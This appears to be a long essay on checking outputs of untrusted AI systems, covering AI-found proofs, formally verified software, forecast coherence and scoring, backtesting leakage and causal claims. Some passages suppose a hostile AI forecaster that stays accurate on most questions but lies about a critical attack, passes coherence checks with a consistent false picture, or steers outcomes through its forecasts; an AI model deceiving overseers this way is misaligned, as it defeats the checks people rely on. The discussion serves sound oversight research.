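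Once someone has published a good question, finding a proof may now take very little work. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes the new way to do research as giving a model a link to an open problem, adding a few words of encouragement and waiting an hour or two. Preparing the question takes more care. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous, and Quanta Magazine (2026) credits Thomas Bloom with working out the most sensible version of each. Left to Solve's *57,410 open math problems, attacked by AI agents* has Lean statements for only 1,939 of its problems, or about 3%.

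People also cannot fix a shortage of useful questions by generating more questions. Anyone can ask for a digit of pi that nobody has computed, but the answer would teach nobody anything. Tao (2026) compares the situation to a country that is surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water.

In October 2025, five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for the largest value of a measure of complexity for ways of shuffling a deck. They noticed that its program became much shorter when the number of cards was a power of two. They had to work out why before they recognized that AlphaEvolve had constructed large hypercubes (cubes in many dimensions) inside a structure that specialists had studied for 50 years. One of the mathematicians, Jordan Ellenberg, said they had asked for something else and hadn't expected the hypercubes to be there.

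OpenAI's October results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which bears on approximation problems such as Max Cut. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found that the proof relies on a completely new kind of code, which she called "some alien craziness". Litt's remark about models that just plow ahead was fair in February but no longer describes the best models.

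Treating statements and proofs as separate jobs may be a mistake. Bessis quotes Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who cares most about definitions, as saying that mathematicians can find the right ones only by working on problems that require a new concept, not by pure thought. If so, a fast prover can help them find good definitions as well as expose bad ones, because it shows sooner which problems the existing concepts can handle. The help will be limited while its proofs are unreadable, but Sernau's group needed only five days to shorten the Riemann proof by a factor of more than 200.

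## Software delivered with machine-checked proofs

A theorem about a program that millions of people run can be useful as soon as someone proves it, whereas famous theorems often change little in practice. Such theorems are possible because every instruction in a program can have an exact meaning. An untrusted system could therefore deliver a program with a proof that the program meets a specification. If a checker accepts the proof, the user doesn't have to read the program.

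### A sorting routine

Suppose someone asks for a routine that sorts a list of numbers. The specification has two conditions:

- Ordered: no number in the output is larger than the one after it.
- Permutation: every number occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input.

The routine that arrives sets the first number aside, sorts the rest in the same way, and then inserts the first number just before the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The proof covers lists of every length:

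1. The routine returns an empty list unchanged, which meets both conditions.
2. Suppose it is correct for all lists of n numbers. Given n + 1 numbers, it first turns the last n into an ordered permutation of themselves.
3. It then inserts the remaining number, x. Everything before x is smaller and everything after it is at least as large, so the list is ordered. The insertion doesn't add, remove or change any other number, so the list is also a permutation of the input.

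Without the permutation condition, a routine that always returns an empty list would pass. Requiring the right length would still allow a list of zeros. Requiring the same set of values isn't enough either, because 3, 1, 3 could come back as 1, 1, 3. If the numbers were payments, the accounts would be wrong even though the proof was valid.

Together the two conditions determine the output completely, but they don't limit what else the program does. It could send the list to a stranger, delete a file, or take a century to finish. This is why Halberstadt's sorting program could start a war despite having a valid proof. In Lean, a function from lists to lists can't do much except return a list. But a C program can call the operating system to open files and send messages, so its specification must state which calls it may make. Even if every output is correct, a cryptographic routine that takes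 slightly longer for some keys than for others may reveal the key to someone who times it.

The University of Washington's *Lecture* on verification gives an example of a specification that looks complete but misses an error. It requires that encoding any number as two bytes and then decoding them gives the same number. For 258, which is 1 × 256 + 2, the intended format stores the 2 first and then the 1. If the encoding and decoding routines both use the opposite order, they still satisfy the specification, but any other program that follows the format will read 513.

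### Which software has a settled specification

For some kinds of software, many users already agree on what counts as correct:

| Software | Shared criterion | What the criterion leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler, which translates source code into machine code | The machine code behaves as the source code prescribes | Speed |
| Cryptographic routine | The output matches the published standard | Whether the standard is secure, and whether timing reveals the key |
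| Parser, which reads a file format | It accepts exactly the valid files and extracts their contents | Whether the contents are true or harmless |
| File system | Saved data survives a crash | A disk that fails |
| Any program (memory safety) | It never reads or writes memory it isn't entitled to use | Wrong results |

Interfaces, recommendation systems and most business software have no such criterion. Someone can prove that a recommendation system never shows posts from blocked accounts, but not that its recommendations are good. An online shop's rules on refunds and discounts may be partly in a contract and partly in employees' heads. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof can't exclude them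 until someone has written down the rules.

Parts of business software can still be specified precisely. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes proving a rule meant to ensure that accounts on a blockchain can pay their fees. The attempt exposed a mistake in the design before anyone started writing the program. The first proof covered only a mathematical model of the rule. The company later proved that the C++ function behaves exactly like the model.

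Even widely used software may lack a definition of correct behaviour. Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that Python has a manual, but in practice "Python" means whatever CPython, its main implementation, does. They had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean, test each copy against the original, and prove properties of the copy. By November the agents had covered 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for errors that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. The manual offers little guidance on most of these odd cases, so somebody had to decide which behaviour was a bug.

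When the task is to translate or speed up an existing program, the old program can serve as the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* presents a tool that reads source code in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean, and generates the theorem that any correct Lean translation must satisfy. This saves people from writing a specification, but a faithful translation preserves the original's mistakes.

### Verified software before AI

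The best-known verified program is seL4, the kernel (central part) of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes its proof as covering full functional correctness, meaning that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. This is a much stronger guarantee than never crashing.

Estimates of the effort needed to verify seL4 differ. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for every line of C. The University of Washington lecture gives 25 to 30 person-years, and about 10 to repeat the work. Part of the original effort went into tools that later projects could reuse. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, cites the project's finding that its engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs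 as on designing and writing the kernel. Ironclad, a later project, took 3 person-years for 6,500 lines. That is about five times as many lines per person-year as seL4 on the lower estimate, but still far too slow for most software.

The strongest evidence that the effort is worthwhile comes from compilers. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its machine code behaves like the source. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale verification. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah reported on three years of testing compilers with randomly generated programs. They found more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested had at some point silently produced wrong code. CompCert's errors were in parts without a proof or in its description of the processor. After these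 were fixed, the testers found no more wrong code from CompCert in about six years of processor time, while they kept finding it from the other compilers.

Verified cryptographic code also runs in the Linux kernel, Firefox, Chrome and Python, so such code can be fast enough for everyday use. But this use is weaker evidence than the compiler study because nobody ran the same tests on comparable unverified code.

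Verified programs can still fail because of errors in the parts their proofs don't cover. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems. They found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered, but they found 16 bugs in the specifications, the verification tools, and the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the disk. Some of these bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. A year later, researchers at the University of Texas found that FSCQ, a file system with a proof that it survives crashes, could lose data because of an optimization in its unverified outer layer.

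Hardware can break a proof's assumptions too. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack on processors that save time by guessing which instructions come next. The processor discards the results of wrong guesses, but the discarded work leaves traces that an attacker can use to work out secrets in memory. A proof that relied on the official description of each instruction could not have ruled out the attack, because those descriptions omitted the traces.

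### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the verification company Theorem. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzz test can run for years without trying the one input that would cause a crash. Claude turned such tests into theorems about every input up to a certain size and then proved them.

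EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 test programs for 123 libraries in OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source software. The proofs show that each program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer has the program check as it runs). The number of possible inputs has about 150 million digits, so testing could not come close to trying them all.

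The theorems hold under these conditions:

- The program runs on a RISC-V processor, a simpler design than those in most laptops and phones.
- It runs as a single thread, so no two parts run at once.
- All its code is in one file, with nothing loaded from elsewhere when it starts.
- Linux behaves as the model describes and provides a fixed amount of memory.

The proofs cover only the code that the test programs run, so they don't cover library functions that those programs never call.

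OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. *Claude обнаружил сотни скрытых уязвимостей в ПО*, a Ukrainian news site's account, lists several:

- a counter that fell below zero during decompression, so that the program could write outside its memory
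- an error in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of data and more than 2 GB of memory
- a read outside the permitted range that depended on the order of file operations
- a flaw in libexpat, a popular parser for the XML format
- a logic error that let someone get around a restriction on loading files

Where the code had a bug, Claude patched it and proved the theorem for the patched version. Users benefit only once the library's maintainers accept the patch, and maintainers already have a long backlog of flaws found by AI.

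These theorems would also be much less reassuring if hostile programmers had written the libraries. A program that accepts a secret master password could still satisfy them, because it need never crash. Excluding memory errors is very useful for existing code by honest programmers, since these errors are among its most dangerous flaws, but the specification for an untrusted answerer's program also has to exclude behaviour that nobody asked for. Anthropic's project came closer to this in a smaller case, where Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression routine, matches its published standard.

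### Getting closer to the software people run

Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on other processors and with glibc, a more complicated version of the standard C library than the one in the proofs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, illustrates the difference with the routine for comparing pieces of text, which even a simple program runs as it starts up. The routine takes 14 instructions with 4 jumps in the library that Anthropic's project used, and 316 instructions with 45 jumps in the glibc version that Leip's team had to handle.

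Leip's team began in mid-September and published its first proof on October 30. It covers an entire run of a program built with glibc for x86, the processor design used in most laptops and servers. The proof assumes one particular processor, memory requests that always succeed, and no outside interference. It does not rule out a crash during start-up, before the main part of the program begins.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) went further by proving security properties of software that people already use, the unmodified machine code of libsignal, which is the library behind the messaging app Signal. One property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read old messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, and the proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor,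 which people have to get right. That is only 0.4% of the length of the proofs, but still more than 500 pages at 50 lines a page. Like other security reductions, proofs of this kind can also depend on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard.

### Cheaper proofs, difficult specifications

In little more than a year, AI has greatly reduced the work needed to prove things about software. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a test on 189 small programming tasks in which the best model, with one try per task, completed 3.6% of the proofs. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert was surprised at how many complex steps Claude could prove alone, but still had to act as its project manager. The work on the 123 libraries took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof, 900 times as many as seL4. That comparison overstates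 AI's achievement, because its proofs are long-winded and mostly show only that programs don't crash. Even so, no team of people could have done this work in a few weeks.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected this to change which software is worth verifying. Since a checker rejects any invalid proof, Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. Proofs that are easy to produce could also reduce maintenance costs. Changing a verified program usually breaks its proof, so people used to structure proofs carefully to make them repairable. Langley suggests that this structure may matter much less if a model can just write a new proof.

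No checker can reject a specification for failing to express what people want. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, give an example from a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues. An AI tool had to formalize the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The tool declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. An if-then statement is automatically true when its condition can never be met, so the false claim became provable. Someone could "verify" any program the same way, by assuming something about its input that never holds.

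Other results suggest that such mistakes are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematical statements into formal ones. Its translations compiled 89.5% of the time but matched the original meaning only 60.5% of the time. In another study, models judging AI-written software specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

A proof can also be about the wrong program. When researchers asked Claude to model how the program Etcd keeps several computers in agreement, it returned roughly the textbook algorithm, which had little to do with Etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend having an ordinary program translate the code by fixed rules, because people can then correct a faulty rule once for all programs. The Ethereum Foundation still lists such translation among the unproved assumptions behind its own proofs. Proofs about machine code, like those for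 libsignal, don't require translating the source code, but they depend on an accurate description of the processor.

Random testing takes less work and can expose a bad formal model, though it can't prove that a model is right. Anthropic's project also produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal model of CPython's behavior. OpenNET reports that the interpreter and CPython gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. The remaining 0.05%, or roughly 850 programs, were known borderline cases.

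In GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype for teams that use AI agents, people agree on what the software should do, an agent writes it with a proof, and tests cover whatever nobody can prove. Time spent on the specification is easiest to justify for shared components. Millions of users can rely on one careful specification of a compression format, but a company with its own payroll rules has to pay for the whole specification itself, and pay again whenever the rules change.

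## Forecasts and causal claims before the outcome is known

Suppose a farmer asks an untrusted system whether next summer will be dry enough to ruin the wheat harvest. Everything known today is compatible with both a good harvest and a bad one, so the system can't prove either. The farmer will know by the end of summer, but has to choose a crop in spring.

A probability is even harder to confirm. If the system forecasts a 70% chance of a ruined harvest and the harvest is good, the forecast may still have been reasonable, because it gave a good harvest a 30% chance. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

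Some parts of a forecast can be checked before the outcome is known. A checker can confirm that the rainfall records cited in a flood forecast are genuine, but not that the forecast considers all the important evidence. If the forecast comes from a stated model, the checker can also confirm the derivation. For example, if a river has a 2% chance of flooding each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one flood in 30 years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. The arithmetic is certain, but the 2% and the independence are assumptions, and a changing climate could make both wrong.

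### Betting against an incoherent forecast

A checker can also test whether several forecasts fit together. Forecasts are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. Suppose the system gives the farmer these three:

- a dry summer (A): 0.6
- a failed harvest (B), if the summer is dry: 0.5
- a dry summer and a failed harvest: 0.4

They can't all be right, because the first two imply that the third is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Anyone who could bet at the system's own odds would be sure to make money. Treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and make three trades:

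1. Buy the ticket on B given A for $0.50. If the summer isn't dry, the seller refunds the price.
2. Buy half a ticket on A for $0.30.
3. Sell a ticket on A and B together for $0.40.

The trades cost $0.40 overall, and they bring in $0.50 whatever happens:

| Outcome | Ticket on B given A | Half ticket on A | Ticket sold | Profit after the $0.40 cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry summer, failed harvest | +$1.00 | +$0.50 | −$1.00 | $0.10 |
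| Dry summer, good harvest | $0 | +$0.50 | $0 | $0.10 |
| No dry summer | +$0.50 | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins in every case. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a finite collection of forecasts is coherent exactly when there is no Dutch book against it. Finding the most profitable Dutch book is a linear program, so duality applies here too. If there is no Dutch book, some division of probability among the possible outcomes reproduces every forecast. For the probabilities of n events, this never requires more than n + 1 outcomes, so a coherent system can give a short proof of its coherence.

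Coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong. Suppose another system gives 0.02, 0.5 and 0.01 for the same three questions. Since 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, there is no Dutch book. But if six summers in ten have been dry and nothing has changed, a farmer who believes the 0.02 forecast will be unprepared for the most likely outcome. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

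A dishonest system could pass every coherence check by inventing one false picture of the future and calculating all its probabilities from it. These checks are therefore better at catching careless systems than dishonest ones.

### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

The first systematic tests caught many careless forecasts. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 versions, to two OpenAI models and scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of cases that scored above 0.2.

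| Check | What it requires | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts of, say, the 100-metre world record never get slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

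Random variation between runs accounted for less than a fifth of the large paraphrase failures. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, negation failures fell to 2.9%, but paraphrase failures rose to 17.3%. A system can therefore improve on one check without becoming more coherent in general.

Most of these questions were about events years away, so the experiment couldn't show whether consistent forecasts were also more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used questions that already had answers, 242 from forecasting websites and 1,000 based on news articles. All concerned events after the models' training data ended. The team applied ten checks and measured each violation by the profit a gambler could guarantee from it. A forecast failed if it was at least as inconsistent as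 giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on the website questions.

Across the models, inconsistency and forecasting error tended to go together, but the correlation depended heavily on the check:

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional probability, as in the harvest example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
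| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Part of this correlation arises because stronger models do better at most things. Errors on a general knowledge test also correlated with forecasting error, at 0.55 and 0.38. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to satisfy a check, the forecasts became more consistent on that check but not reliably more accurate. A system that answers 50% to every question would pass several of the checks.

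*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models reliably handled events that exclude or imply one another. Andrews and Sarkar set a harder test. They asked 15 models for 14 related probabilities about a stock's next-day return, posing each question in a separate session, and repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date. The average profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked. The more coherent models were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), although the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Adding irrelevant details to a question could make the forecasts ten times as incoherent.

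Repairing inconsistencies between forecasts can make them more accurate if the repair uses the reasoning behind them. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a small model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. This reduced inconsistency by 82% to 90% and forecasting error by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, error fell by only 2.7%. A language model without this training removed every inconsistency but increased the error by 4%. Training for accuracy instead of consistency may be more dependable. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of events also made it more coherent, although it wasn't trained for coherence.

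### Scoring forecasts

Once the outcomes are known, people can score a system's forecasts. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance and reports a probability p. The expected score is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21.

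If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and reports probability p, their expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², where lower is better. This is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Reporting 0.5 would give 0.25, and reporting certainty would give 0.30. A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one, as with the Brier score. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is not strictly proper, because 51% and 99% earn the same credit.

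Calibration is another common measure. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a papal election to show how calibration can mislead. If there are 100 cardinals, a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict the winner. One who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest is less well calibrated but more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, does favour the second forecaster, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

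However, the Brier score is not very sensitive to mistakes about rare events. By the formula above, someone who reports 1% when the right figure is 5% loses only 0.04², or 0.0016, per question on average. Detecting the mistake reliably would take several hundred such questions, and few kinds of disaster provide that many.

A scoring rule can also fail to encourage honesty if only the top scorer wins. Before an evenly matched election, a forecaster could assume that one party will win and base every other forecast on that. Half the time, the forecaster would end up with an outstanding record. Someone who tests many systems and keeps the one with the best score may therefore have picked one whose risky forecasts happened to be right.

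### Testing on past events

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often test systems on past events, asking them to forecast as if from an earlier date. The system may then get the answer in ways that won't be available for events that haven't happened yet.

The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A system tested on this question in 2025 could work out that the answer was no, because the test includes only questions with known answers, and a "yes" could not have been known until she turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and Goel's group found that at least 3.8% of one published set of questions and at least 10% of another had a flaw like this.

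Searches can leak answers too. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned mostly results about American politics, a connection that people made only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Models also sometimes contain information about events after the stated end of their training data. And if the questions come from a prediction market, where people bet on events, a system may find the market's price and copy it.

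A common test for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data ended. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this test is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie applied it to five leading models using only events after training ended, so no model could have memorized the answers. The test still flagged four of them, because models legitimately have more information about the period just before their training ended and do better on questions close to it. The paper proves that forecasts and outcomes alone can't distinguish this advantage from leakage. Researchers need something else as well, such as a second model known to be free of leakage.

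Even a little leaked information about the outcome can distort a test of forecasting ability. If it moves a forecast halfway to the truth, the squared error falls by 75%. The safest test of an untrusted system uses events that haven't happened yet.

### AI systems and the best human forecasters

On tests of that kind, the best AI systems now do about as well as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments between AI systems and professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 systems answered 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI systems trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to be statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

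ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters had last taken part in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate from their results. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges the weakness.

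About half of the overall ForecastBench score comes from prediction-market questions, for which systems can see the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that, after correcting for the number of forecasters tested, none had beaten that price. Copying it would have been enough to match nearly everyone on these questions. The other questions, on topics such as share prices and economic statistics, have no prediction-market price to copy. On those, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

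de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. By August 2026 AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, and de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, considered them close to human performance.

These results are mostly for questions that resolve within months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as the chance of a market crash if a certain party won an election. Both people and AI have also consistently underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, for example, top forecasters saw only a 5% chance of AI solving one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems that year (Alexander, 2026). The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems,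 and in November Alpöge released the proof found with Claude.

### A good record and the next answer

Forecasts can be accurate on average but poor on the most important questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

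Superhuman systems make isolated mistakes too. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela, a chess program that plays far better than any person. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move Leela recommended, its estimate fell to 0%.

A hostile system could do more harm by choosing where to be wrong. Suppose it forecasts honestly on 999 questions and then reports 5% for an attack that it believes has a 60% chance. The expected penalty on that question is 0.55², or about 0.3, which adds only 0.0003 to its average score over 1,000 questions. If that question comes last, the lie doesn't affect the record until it is too late to prevent the attack.

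Checking a random sample of forecasts doesn't solve this problem because the sample can miss a bad forecast, just as a sample of clauses can miss the one bad clause in a contract. It is safer to keep the system from knowing which question matters. A city deciding whether to evacuate before a storm could try to do this by asking about 100 cities at once, but a system that can read the news would see where the storm was heading, and without the news it couldn't forecast the storm well.

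A forecast can also affect its own outcome, and Fluri and colleagues' checks don't account for this. If a trusted system gives a bank a 90% chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and the bank may fail. If it gives 5%, they may leave their money in and the bank may survive. The system would earn a good score either way, so nobody could tell from its record that it had chosen the outcome.

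### Claims about cause and effect

Even waiting for the outcome doesn't supply all the evidence for a causal claim. If someone takes a training course and earns $20,000 the next year, nobody can observe what they would have earned without the course.

Accurate conditional forecasts don't fill this gap. For example, Alexander asks whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer might be yes even if voting for Democrats doesn't harm the economy, because a bad economy under a Republican president both helps the Democrats win and continues afterwards. To test whether AI systems can tell this kind of correlation from a causal effect, the Forecasting Research Institute uses the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what happens, which policymakers can't do with a real economy.

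The best substitute for a certificate of a causal claim is randomization. Suppose a government draws lots to choose five of ten villages for a supply of mosquito nets. If nets made no difference to any village, the chance that the chosen five would have the five lowest infection rates is 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to choose five villages from ten. As in an interactive proof, the test works because nobody could predict the draw. The draw ensures that nobody deliberately gave the nets to healthier villages, and it lets us calculate how likely luck alone would be to produce such a result. It doesn't rule out faulty measurements or show that nets would work as well elsewhere.

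Often the treatment wasn't randomized, so researchers have to compare people who received it with similar people who didn't. This works only if unconfoundedness holds, meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who got the treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared without it. No data can prove this assumption, but several checks can expose some failures.

A negative control is a comparison in which there should be no effect. For example, researchers who suspect that smoking during pregnancy lowers birth weight can also look at fathers' smoking, which reflects many of the same family circumstances but should affect the baby much less. If fathers' smoking appears to matter just as much as mothers', those circumstances are probably responsible for much of the apparent effect. A placebo outcome is a negative control that the treatment can't have changed, such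 as earnings before a training course. If the course seems to have affected past earnings, the people who took it must have differed from the comparison group from the start. Passing these tests makes a hidden difference less likely only if that difference would also have shown up in the control comparison.

A sensitivity bound gives the size of the hidden difference needed to explain a result away. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues applied this idea to smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Suppose a hidden trait, such as a gene, caused the extra cancers and smoking caused none. A trait found in a share p of smokers and a share q of non-smokers can raise smokers' relative risk to at most p/q, so it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. A checker can confirm this bound, but people have to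 judge whether such a trait is plausible.

### A job-training program that tested the methods

National Supported Work, an American program in the 1970s, gave people with very poor job prospects up to a year of training and then helped them find work. About half of the participants in the evaluation were randomly assigned to a group that got no training, so researchers had a trustworthy estimate of the effect. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde used that estimate to test other methods of estimating the effect, as Imbens and Xu (2024) recount in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*.

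In the experiment, the training raised 1978 earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the randomly chosen control group with people from national surveys and tried to recover the same figures by statistical adjustment. Men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 in the two main survey groups. Many of the adjusted estimates were large and negative, as if the training had reduced earnings. The estimates also varied widely between methods, and standard tests of model fit were little help in choosing among them.

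In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion. They used only men whose 1974 earnings were known, which left 62% of the trained men in LaLonde's sample. They also discarded survey members who were unlike anyone in the program. Their estimates came close to $1,794, the experimental result for this smaller group.

Imbens and Xu found that once the groups are comparable in this way, several modern methods give similar answers. But the placebo tests on earlier earnings generally fail, so the groups still seem to differ in ways that nobody recorded. If they do, methods that all rely on unconfoundedness can agree on a wrong answer.

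LaLonde tried seven methods with six comparison groups, so without the experiment, an untrusted analyst could have chosen among 42 estimates for each sex. An analyst who publishes the data and code can prove that an estimate follows from the chosen method, but not that the choice was fair. Fixing the method before anyone sees the results prevents the analyst from choosing it for the result it gives, but in LaLonde's case the fixed method could easily have been one that made a helpful program look harmful.

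## Policy advice and value judgments

People can eventually check a forecast against the outcome, even if it comes too late to help. But no outcome settles whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, because people could still disagree about whether the toll was right even if traffic sped up exactly as predicted. They can, however, check some of the smaller questions this one contains.

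### Dividing up a toll

Since January 2025, most cars have had to pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak hours. Nessen (2026), in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*, reports that the US government now offers $100 million in grants to help other large cities do the same and take similar steps. Suppose one of these cities asks an untrusted system for advice. The answer would mix at least five kinds of statement:

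| Kind | Example | What people can confirm | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | Driving in on 230 days a year costs $2,070 | All of it | Nothing |
| Legal fact | The government can't withdraw its approval later | What the laws and rulings say | How the next court will read them |
| Modelled effect | New York's toll made traffic in the zone 11% faster | That the figure follows from the data and method | How fast traffic would have been without the toll |
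| Forecast | Air near the highways won't get dirtier | The outcome, once it is too late to choose | Nearly everything beforehand |
| Value judgment | Faster trips for most people justify the cost to those who pay | Whether it fits other stated principles | Whether it is right |

Readers can catch some bad policy advice with simple arithmetic. New York's congestion toll raised $500 million in a year (Uebelacker 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*). That equals about 152,000 full-price car tolls a day, so a city that expects 50,000 cars a day can't raise as much at the same price.

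Legal claims are easy to check when a court has already ruled. Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing* reports that an appeals court rejected two suburban counties' claim that the toll unconstitutionally restricts the right to travel, and anyone can read the ruling. Whether the government could withdraw its approval of the toll is harder to check. In March 2026, a judge ruled against its attempt to do so, but the government appealed. Yemi's *Trump DOJ scrambles for new excuse after judge’s 'breathtaking' rebuke* describes its new argument that the agency can change its mind at any time. A reader can confirm that the law contains no clause saying so, but the judges will have to decide whether the agency has that power anyway.

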